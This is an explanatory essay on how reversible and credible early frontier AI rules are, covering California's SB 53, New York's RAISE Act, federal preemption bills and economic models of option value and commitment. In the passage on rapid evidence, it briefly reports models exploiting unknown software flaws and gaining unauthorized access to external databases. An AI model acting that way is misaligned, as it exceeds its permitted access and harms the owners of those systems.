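# Reversibility and credibility in early rules for frontier AI

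## What do reversibility and credibility mean for a rule on frontier AI?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments are now writing the first binding rules for these companies, mostly about testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing safety plans and reporting accidents. Nobody yet knows which of these rules will work, so lawmakers have a reason to make them easy to change. Companies, investors and citizens may therefore wonder how long the rules will last.

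Reversibility is how easily and quickly a government can repeal, relax or tighten a rule, in law and in practice. Credibility is how far the people a rule affects expect it to stay in force and expect officials to apply it as written. Reversibility depends mostly on legal procedure and politics. Credibility is an expectation, so it can change while the text of the rule stays the same. Making a rule easier to reverse often makes it less credible, but a rule can have both qualities or neither. If nobody wants to cancel a rule, people may expect it to last even though an agency could cancel it tomorrow. A statute that is nearly impossible to repeal may lack credibility because no one enforces it.

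California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) looks quite different depending on whether one puts reversibility or credibility first. The law, which took effect in January 2026, lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it and report serious incidents, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, presents it largely as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It already lists things the state will need to strengthen, including its capacity to evaluate models and its response to AI that automates AI research. On this view, the legislature should expect to rewrite SB 53, so the law should be as easy to change as possible.

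A company that has to comply with a law must decide whether to build a permanent compliance department or hire a few consultants, and the answer depends on how long the law will last. Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, and California's SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as the governor signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In September 2026 the most far-reaching safety bill in Congress, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By early December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills, including Trahan's revised version, none of which would preempt stronger state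 laws. A sensible estimate of how long SB 53 would last therefore changed between September and December, even though its text stayed the same.

### A moving target

The word "frontier" itself makes it hard to keep a rule fixed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They included models that only *might* have such abilities because no one can reliably predict when the abilities will appear. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first approximation. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung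 and colleagues (2024) instead used a relative test, which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

Under the relative test, the set of models a rule covers changes with every major release. A fixed threshold of computing power has a different weakness, since better data and algorithms let developers build equally capable models while staying below it. Either rule will need revising, whatever its legal form.

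### How hard each legal form is to undo

The table below ranks the main forms a US federal rule can take, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Legal form | Who can undo it, and how fast |
| --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement | Any company that signed it can walk away the same day, and so can the government. |
| Executive order | The president who signed it, or any successor, can revoke it in a day with another order. |
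| Interim final rule (a regulation that binds at once and takes public comments afterwards) | The agency can change or withdraw it once it has read the comments, often within months. |
| Ordinary regulation | The agency must propose the repeal, take comments, answer them and then issue the repeal, which usually takes a year or more. |
| Statute with an expiry date (a sunset clause) | Congress can let it lapse on that date by doing nothing, but must pass a new statute to end it sooner. |
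| Permanent statute | Only Congress can end it, by passing a new statute that the president signs or by overriding a veto, and this can take years. |

The ranking is rough. A statute that expires in six months will probably end before most regulations do. Congress can use a fast procedure to cancel recent regulations by simple majority if the president agrees, and courts can block any of the binding forms, sometimes within weeks. But the top and bottom of the table are far apart, and there are already examples from frontier AI at the top.

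President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of AI systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

In late September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pact at first had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor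 model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dates make the pact slightly more credible, because outsiders can now see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't make it any harder for a company to leave.

The table also leaves out changes that need no repeal. An agency can stop enforcing a regulation or start interpreting it differently, and its room to do so depends on how precisely lawmakers drafted the rule. Schuett and colleagues compare specific rules, such as an order to test models by a particular protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure". A specific rule gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly. A principle adapts, and it can stay on the books for decades while its practical meaning shifts with each new head of the agency.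 This makes it durable in law but quite reversible in practice.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and probably moving toward specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they accept that anyone who doubts their assumptions may prefer more specific rules from the start. The assumption about uncertainty looks fair for companies as rich as the largest developers, but weaker for the smaller auditing and testing firms that such a system also needs.

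### The rule, the money and the harm

Lawmakers can repeal a rule, but companies may not recover the money they spent because of it, and the harm it was meant to prevent may not be repairable.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). To meet that deadline, a company needs people on call, software that logs what its models do, and lawyers who know what counts as an incident. New York's legislature could repeal the act in a single session. The company could then move the staff to other work and perhaps find another use for the software, but it would not recover the salaries it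 had already paid, which economists call a sunk cost.

Disclosure can be even more permanent. Critics of SB 53 at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that publishing detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Competitors or hackers who obtained that information would still have it if the law were repealed.

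SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic summarizes as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. Money can repair some of the damage but few of the injuries. The harm may also be hard to reverse because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, models can spread rapidly, and people can get hold of them without their safeguards. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no later rule can recall the copies. Rules can do lasting harm too, for instance if a strict one delays a useful medicine or drives a young company out of business.

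The money and the harm also depend on how long people expect the rule to last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing laboratory costs $30 million, has no resale value, and saves a company $10 million each year a testing rule stays in force. The company knows the rule will last the first year. If it thinks the rule has an even chance of surviving each year after that, it expects two years of use on average, worth $20 million, and does not build. If it puts the yearly chance of survival at nine in ten, it expects ten years, worth $100 million before interest, and builds. Companies that doubt a rule will tend to buy compliance they can cancel, so some of the protection lawmakers hoped for never gets built. Whether a reversible rule is still worthwhile depends on which of the losses are permanent. Economists study this question under the name of option value, the gain from keeping a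 choice open until more is known.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for keeping rules easy to change assumes that lawmakers will learn something in time to use it. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, is the classic account of why this learning tends to come late. Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its effects to choose the right one. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. He gave the example of the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to an early British royal commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer choices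 that they could correct cheaply if they proved wrong.

Singer and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". If governments respond to AI too early, they risk entrenching ineffective policies, and if they wait, they may leave society open to serious risks. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, but in the evidence dilemma the rules can as well. Companies organize departments around them, and other governments copy them, as New York and Illinois have done with SB 53's approach. Each copy makes a poor definition harder to correct.

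Evidence about the risks of frontier AI has come quickly. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues pointed to models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorized access to external databases. Legislation is slower. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills in Congress, would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

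One response is to begin with rules that mainly produce information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument when the concern is mistakes in the rules, since a disclosure duty that turns out to be useless does limited damage. It is weaker when the concern is harm from AI, because a published safety plan does not itself stop a dangerous release.

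### Who has to believe the rule

Investors need to believe a rule will last because they commit money years in advance. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited uncertainty about which laws might apply to harm from chatbots, according to Duball. Investors may find a strict rule whose cost they can estimate easier to accept than a mild one that might become twice as strict next year. The same applies to anyone investing in an auditing firm, which may have customers only because of the rule.

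For a rule to be credible, the companies it covers have to believe that it will last and that it will bind their rivals too. A safety test that delays a launch by a month hurts a company much less if every competitor faces the same delay. If a company suspects that officials will quietly excuse a rival, it has less reason to comply carefully, and the law's wording does little to restore that reason.

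Unlike companies, ordinary people cannot inspect a model themselves and have to rely on officials to do it. They mostly fear that a rule will be relaxed without their knowledge, while companies are more likely to fear sudden tightening. Some members of the public take personal risks because they trust a rule. For example, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers at frontier companies, and an employee who does so is relying on that protection to still exist when the employer finds out.

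### Rules in force in December 2026

In the United States, the binding rules written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53 applies now. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and developers must register by January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute, and the three federal bills remain proposals. The White House pact is voluntary, although Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current practice already amounts, in effect, to approval before release. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious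 incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the act's original timetable, these duties applied from August 2025 and the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

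## When is a rule that can be undone worth more than a permanent one, or none?

Congress could pass the pending frontier AI bills as a law meant to last, pass a version that is easy to repeal, or pass nothing and wait for more evidence. Economists compare choices like these by assigning a numerical value to flexibility, a method that goes back to a problem about wild land.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when a society should develop a wilderness if development is irreversible and people will learn more later about how much they value the land. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected gains from developing and from preserving, and the larger one determines the choice. Arrow and Fisher showed that this undervalues preservation, because a society that leaves the land alone can still develop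 it after learning more. They called the extra value of preservation quasi-option value, and it exists even for a planner who does not dislike risk. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building today has an expected profit of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773.

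Governments can make the same mistake as a company that builds too soon. In a law review article on offshore oil drilling, Livermore (2013) argued that officials often treat drilling as a now-or-never choice and so misjudge the value of delay.

Compliance costs that cannot be recovered give a regulator a reason to delay a rule, but harm that cannot be repaired is a reason not to delay.

### A rule in two periods

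Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule for frontier AI costs 10 in each of two periods. There is a one in three chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents harm of 30 a period; otherwise it prevents none. In period 2 everyone learns whether the danger is real. Each value below is the average gain compared with never having a rule, ignoring interest.

A permanent rule costs 20 in total and has a one in three chance of averting a loss of 60. Its average benefit is 20, so its net value is 0.

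Suppose that lawmakers can repeal the rule for free. In period 1 it breaks even, since it costs 10 and averts 10 on average. In period 2 they keep it only if the danger is real, in which case it gains 30 − 10 = 20. That has a one in three chance, so the repealable rule is worth 6.67.

If lawmakers wait instead, they gain nothing in period 1 and have the same choice in period 2, so waiting is also worth 6.67. Waiting and passing a rule they can undo both keep their options open, and so far there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

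Lasting harm is the reason to prefer the rule. Suppose that if the danger is real and there is no rule in period 1, the harm causes a further 15 of damage that no rule starting in period 2 or later can repair. A rule in force from the start prevents this damage, which adds 15 ÷ 3 = 5 to its value.

Repeal also has a cost in practice, because officials have to go through the procedure and companies have to unwind the systems they built. Lawmakers repeal the rule only if the danger turns out not to be real, which happens two times in three, so the repealable rule's expected value falls by two thirds of the cost of repeal.

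| Choice | Value with no lasting damage | Value with lasting damage of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent rule | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then pass a rule if the danger is real | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Rule now, with free repeal | 6.67 | 11.67 |
| Rule now, with repeal costing 6 | 2.67 | 7.67 |
| Rule now, with repeal costing 9 | 0.67 | 5.67 |

With lasting damage, the repealable rule is worth 11.67 minus two thirds of the cost of repeal, so it beats waiting if repeal costs less than 7.5. If repeal costs more than 10, lawmakers would keep even a useless rule, because keeping it for one more period costs only 10. The rule is then permanent in practice and worth 5, even if the statute allows repeal.

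The threshold is sensitive to the other figures. If the rule costs 12 per period instead of 10, it is better than waiting only if repeal costs less than 4.5.

### Learning and acting on it

This assumes that lawmakers learn the truth in period 2. If they don't, they face the same gamble as before, on which the rule exactly breaks even. Waiting is then worth nothing, while a rule passed in period 1 is still worth 5 because it prevents the lasting damage. The case for delay therefore depends more on new evidence than the case for acting now does, so people who want to delay a rule need to explain where that evidence will come from.

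The power to repeal a rule also has no value if lawmakers would keep the rule whatever the evidence showed.

Finally, the value of a repealable rule depends on whether Congress acts on the evidence. Suppose that repeal is free but Congress repeals a useless rule only half the time. The repealable rule is then worth 5 + 3.33 = 8.33. If Congress also passes a needed rule only half the time once the danger is clear, waiting is worth only 3.33. But if Congress always passes needed rules and never repeals useless ones, it should wait, because waiting is worth 6.67 and the repealable rule is worth 5. An automatic expiry date changes these odds, since a useless rule then ends without a vote.

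Business researchers have similarly criticized companies that call every postponed decision an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how companies should adopt AI, cites their warning that a real option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision at the end.

### Rules that produce the evidence

In the example, the truth becomes known without anyone having to uncover it. But companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI, and governments may see it only if a rule requires companies to share it.

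Suppose that nobody learns anything by period 2 unless companies must report their test results in period 1, and that reporting costs 1. Waiting without reports is worth nothing. Requiring the reports and then passing the full rule only if the danger is real is worth 6.67 − 1 = 5.67, even though the reports themselves avert no harm. Tewari derives the same condition for companies deciding whether to run a small trial of an AI system. The trial beats waiting exactly when the know-how it builds is worth more than the trial costs.

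Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build learning into the rule. Their regulator first decides whether a company may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to allow a public release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that this works better than taxing developers for expected harm, partly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

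A strict rule can also prevent a government from gathering evidence. If a government bans a kind of model early on, it will learn little about how people would have used such models. Reporting duties mostly avoid this problem.

### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to AI legislation. Rinehart thinks that hurrying the law to catch up with technology, the usual response, is often wrong, because a regulator holds a "regulatory real option", meaning authority that it can use now or save until it knows more. A hurried law uses up the option and may regulate the wrong thing. Rinehart also argues that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, besides consumer protection law and the power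 to recall products.

Some historical evidence supports this argument. The US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to manage home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock give both examples in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, although they want governments to do much more than wait.

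Rinehart compares acting now with acting later but leaves out acting now and undoing it. In the two-period example, waiting is no better than adopting a rule that can be repealed without difficulty, so the argument depends on repeal being difficult. It may well be, and Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But lawmakers could answer the argument by writing a law that is easy enough to undo.

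The essay also gives little weight to lasting damage. Rinehart answers critics who fear waiting by saying that existing legal tools are robust, that Congress rather than the states should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But the power to recall products doesn't help once anyone can download a model. And if detection matters most, someone has to do it, which is a fairly good argument for a mandatory reporting rule.

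### The case for acting early

The opposite position starts from the risk that some harms are permanent. A government that waits for proof may not get it until such a harm has occurred.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs. The letter said developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

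An early rule can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose the chance of real danger in the example is one in a hundred instead of one in three, and repeal costs 7.5. An early rule then beats waiting if the lasting damage exceeds about 1,700, or 170 times the cost of the rule per period. That is a lot of damage for an ordinary industrial accident, but not for a pandemic started with an AI system's help.

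Institutions may improve and still fall behind, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Some people argue that institutions will adapt as they did for aviation and nuclear energy, and the paper accepts those examples as proof that institutions can improve. But past success does not show whether the safeguards on a particular system will be adequate.

Winter and Bullock object more persuasively that, with stakes this large, even a tiny probability of catastrophe would justify almost any restriction. The same reasoning also counts against restrictions, since a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk much, because authoritarian states would continue the research.

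These points are strong objections to a ban but weaker ones to a rule that costs 10, averts 10 in harm on average in its first period and has a good chance of preventing something permanent. A testing requirement, for example, would block few pandemic cures.

People who favored early action also have to explain why the damage has not happened yet. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) wrote in June that the 2023 letter looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. The database break-ins that the Carnegie Endowment's study cited in November did some harm, but far less than a catastrophe would.

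### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock call their own position "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did is a real possibility within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
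- A technology with this much military importance will need some government oversight eventually.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

The last assumption matters most. In the two-period example, lawmakers who wait can start a working rule as soon as they learn the truth. In reality, an agency must first hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain legal powers. Suppose an unprepared government has a one in four chance of getting a rule working in time, and a prepared one has a nine in ten chance. Waiting is then worth 1.67 to the unprepared government and 6 to the prepared one, so preparation is worth more than 4, before counting its cost.

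Winter and Bullock would require companies to report to government and publish safety information, protect whistleblowers, expand official testing of models, tighten security at AI companies and pay government experts more. They would spend an "almost unlimited" amount of public money on these measures, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to preemption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with a federal one. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should decide on a federal approach first and then displace only the state laws that conflict with it.

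**Is the burden on companies small?** Winter and Bullock describe the burden on companies as negligible. Their main evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, which officials dropped after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the reports but did not object to the basic idea.

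This estimate covers sending the report but not preparing it. The emails would have contained safety test results and an account of how the company protected its models from theft. The largest developers mostly do this work already and would pay little extra, so the estimate is reasonable for a few rich companies reporting what they already know.

Other parts of the program are more burdensome. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports and that publishing trade secrets would hurt innovation. An auditor may also need records that do not exist yet. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic assesses its computing power as a single pool and not by individual workload. The company's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety relied on best-effort labels for one week. Before an auditor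 could check a rule on safety spending, the company would need to change how it records its computing use.

The cost also depends on which companies the rule covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue that an agency should define "frontier model" and keep the definition up to date. They are probably right, but lowering the threshold to cover such models could also bring in much poorer companies, for which even a small compliance team is expensive.

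Winter and Bullock's critics say that a government with the power to intervene will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that test reports and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their program, because a government could use those powers against its opponents. But they admit they cannot promise that the government will show restraint.

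A government that only prepares still suffers the lasting damage in period 1. Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will find the program too weak, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That is reasonable, because preparation makes strict rules easier to introduce later, but Bullock is vaguer about when to stop preparing and start regulating. The essay says that a substantive response could become necessary once dire risks are apparent, which may be too late to prevent irreparable harm.

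### What formal models find

Several economists have worked through these problems with more than two periods and with companies that respond to the rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry that has already switched may then be unable to switch back. Society learns by watching. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which one would arrive, then each quiet moment lowers μ according to

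dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

For example, if μ starts at one third and λ is 0.2 a year, five years without disaster lower μ to about 16 percent. A few such years are therefore only mildly reassuring.

In this model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. An industry should switch when the immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster, times the chance that the industry cannot switch back, times everything it would lose afterwards.

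Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output matter more, so a short delay loses relatively little.

Companies ignore some of the harm a technology does to others, so they adopt it too quickly. If a government cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. Lawmakers intend from the start to undo such a ban.

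The result depends on people learning about a technology over time rather than by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster is no more likely to come to light if more industries adopt the technology. The case for delay weakens where people learn mainly through use. Gan cites work by another economist, Joshua Gans, which finds that learning from adoption generally favors faster adoption.

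Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator overseeing a company that learns privately about a technology as it develops it, and that generally wants to develop it further than society would like. The regulator does not know what the company will learn, and looks for the rule with the best result in the worst case.

The best rule charges a fixed fee to take part, adds no further tax on development, and sets a hard limit on how far the company may go. Below the limit, the rule doesn't distort the company's response to bad news, and if even the company wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit protects against a company that remains just optimistic enough to continue when society would not. Without it, a simple tax that rises with development can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case. If the regulator also learns, the limit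 should move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

Their 2026 paper allows for learning both by using the technology and by waiting. In that setting, the best rule is a speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, only this one would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it later, so it works without a binding promise. In principle, a rule can change often and still be credible, because the regulator adjusts it only as everyone expected.

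Gan studies the opposite case, in which a regulator has to fix a rule before knowing how well safety research works. The rule divides a company's computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. Gan starts from a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on forecasters' judgments, not data.

Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research does not also make models more capable, the chance of catastrophe under a fixed rule was within 0.28 percentage points of the chance under a fully informed regulator's choice. Being able to change the rule later would have been worth almost nothing, because what the regulator learned hardly affected which rule was best. Where safety research also speeds up capabilities, the fixed rule did up to 5.9 points worse in Gan's main case. This spillover changes how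 much a rule costs customers, so an informed regulator could have required more safety research.

These small differences do not mean that the fixed rule is safe. In one version, where the danger continues after AI development reaches its endpoint, the rule leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent. Gan also keeps the underlying danger the same in all 13 versions, although real regulators disagree most about how large that danger is.

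All of these models assume a regulator who wants to benefit society. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit also needs a regulator who can see how far a company has scaled up, and they leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. An official who can raise the limit after good test results can also raise it in response to lobbying by the company.

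## Why would a government limit its own power to change a rule?

One reason for a government to give up the power to loosen a rule is that companies will lobby a regulator who has it. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found that, even without lobbying, a well-informed government that wants only what its citizens want can do better by limiting its own power to change policy later.

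### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where it would be better for society if nobody built houses. If the government announced that it would never build dams or levees there, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once the houses are built, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

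Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises when the best choice is to make a promise today and break it later, so people discount the promise from the start. The government in the example makes the best available choice at every step, so it is neither foolish nor short-sighted. But people decide where to live by predicting what the government will do later, and by the time it acts, it can no longer influence their decision. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

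Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone use it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel every patent. Few people would then invest in new inventions. Kydland and Prescott noted that hardly anyone takes that policy seriously. Economists ask how long a patent should last, so governments can evidently keep some promises of this kind.

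In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) treats the trouble that even a well-meaning government has in keeping its promises as the surprising result, because people have always complained about greedy rulers and societies with conflicting goals. Replacing a greedy ruler with a kind one removes the greed, but the kind ruler would still build dams to protect houses on a flood plain after promising not to.

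### Why telephone investors need restrained regulators

A telephone company spends most of its money before it sells any calls. Once its cables are in the ground, a government can cut the permitted price to just above the cost of running the network. The company will keep operating because it would lose more by leaving, and callers, who are also voters, will enjoy the lower prices. Investors who foresee this will not pay for the cables, or will demand a high return for the risk.

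Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, called this danger "administrative expropriation" and compared how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom dealt with it. They found that many kinds of regulatory procedure could work well, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily.

Britain had no constitutional protection against regulatory or government discretion and little experience of regulating private utilities. Yet *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped. One safeguard was the company's license, which contained the price limits. The regulator could change the license only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by a separate competition body.

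Countries also differ in how much flexibility they can allow. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank study of the same five countries, describes a group that can safely give a regulator wide formal discretion. Governments without the safeguards that make this possible tend to fall back on inflexible rules, as *The Institutions of Regulation* notes. Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of institutions from other differences between them, but the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to telephones.

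### Two promises about AI

A government that wants both investment and safety from frontier AI companies has to promise that it will not seize their returns later and that it will still enforce their safety duties when doing so hurts.

The promise to let companies earn returns on their models resembles the one behind patents. A leading model costs a lot to train and little to copy. Once it exists, a government could cap its price, force the company to license it to rivals or impose a special tax, and the public would still have the model. Companies that expect this will invest less in the next one. They may also invest less in safety, since a testing laboratory takes years to pay for itself.

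The promise to enforce a rule resembles the promise about the flood plain. Suppose a law requires a company to withdraw any model that fails a safety test. By the time a model fails, hospitals and payroll firms may depend on it. Withdrawing it would hurt them immediately, while the danger is uncertain, so officials may well grant an exemption. A company that expects an exemption has less reason to spend money on passing the test. It also has a reason to sign up as many customers as possible before the test.

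Governments have long faced this problem with banks, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation among the main examples. A government may promise never to rescue a failing bank, but it will want to rescue one whose failure threatens other banks.

New York's fines for unreported safety incidents are a more credible threat than shutting down a model, because the fines hurt only the developer while a shutdown also hurts users. A law that requires tests before release avoids part of this problem, since nobody depends on the model yet, but officials may still waive the tests for a company that wants to release quickly.

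A government can be credible on one promise and not the other, because it keeps the promise about returns mostly by holding back and the promise about enforcement by acting despite complaints. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and owners can sue. This makes outright seizure expensive, though it does not rule out heavy taxes or price controls. Companies have no comparable reason to expect strict enforcement, because American courts largely let the executive branch decide which lawbreakers to pursue and how aggressively.

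A government can also convince companies that it will act against them without reassuring investors. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted a share offering by the payments company Ant Group, worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to start. After that, companies could hardly doubt that the government would act against the country's largest firms. But investors had little reason to feel safer about their returns, and the episode did not show that officials would apply any particular rule as written.

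### Rule, discretion or escape clause

A small model shows when a government should give up discretion. Let *x* be how far officials relax a safety duty, and let θ be how far circumstances justify relaxing it. Society loses (*x* − θ)², so an error twice as large does four times the damage. Companies and their customers push the government to choose θ + *b* instead of θ.

If the government has full discretion, it always relaxes the duty by *b* too much, and society loses *b*². If it must follow a fixed rule, *x* cannot respond to θ. The best fixed setting is then the average value of θ, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, a measure of how much circumstances vary. Commitment is therefore better when *b*² is greater than the variance, meaning that the pressure is large relative to the adjustments that might be needed.

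Suppose that *b* is 1 and that θ is 0 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise, perhaps because the required test sometimes turns out to reject safe models. A rule fixed at 0 has no loss nine times in ten and a loss of 16 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. The best fixed rule is 0.4, the average of θ, which reduces the average loss to 1.44. Discretion has a loss of 1 every time, so it is better than any fixed rule. If *b* were more than 1.2, the best fixed rule would be better.

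In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still dismiss or override the banker if it accepts a loss. The equivalent here is an escape clause that keeps the duty at 0 unless the government accepts a loss of 2 to override it.

In ordinary times the government would like to relax the duty by 1. Its loss from obeying the rule is 1² = 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from overriding it, so it obeys and society loses nothing. When θ is 4, the government wants to relax the duty by 5. Its loss from obeying would be 5² = 25, so it overrides the rule. Society then loses 1 because the government relaxes the duty too far, plus 2 for the override. This happens one time in ten, so society's average loss is 0.3.

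The table compares these arrangements and shows what happens if the pressure doubles.

| Arrangement | Average loss if *b* = 1 | Average loss if *b* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule fixed at 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rule fixed at 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Full discretion | 1 | 4 |
| Rule at 0, override costs 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Rule at 0, override costs 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

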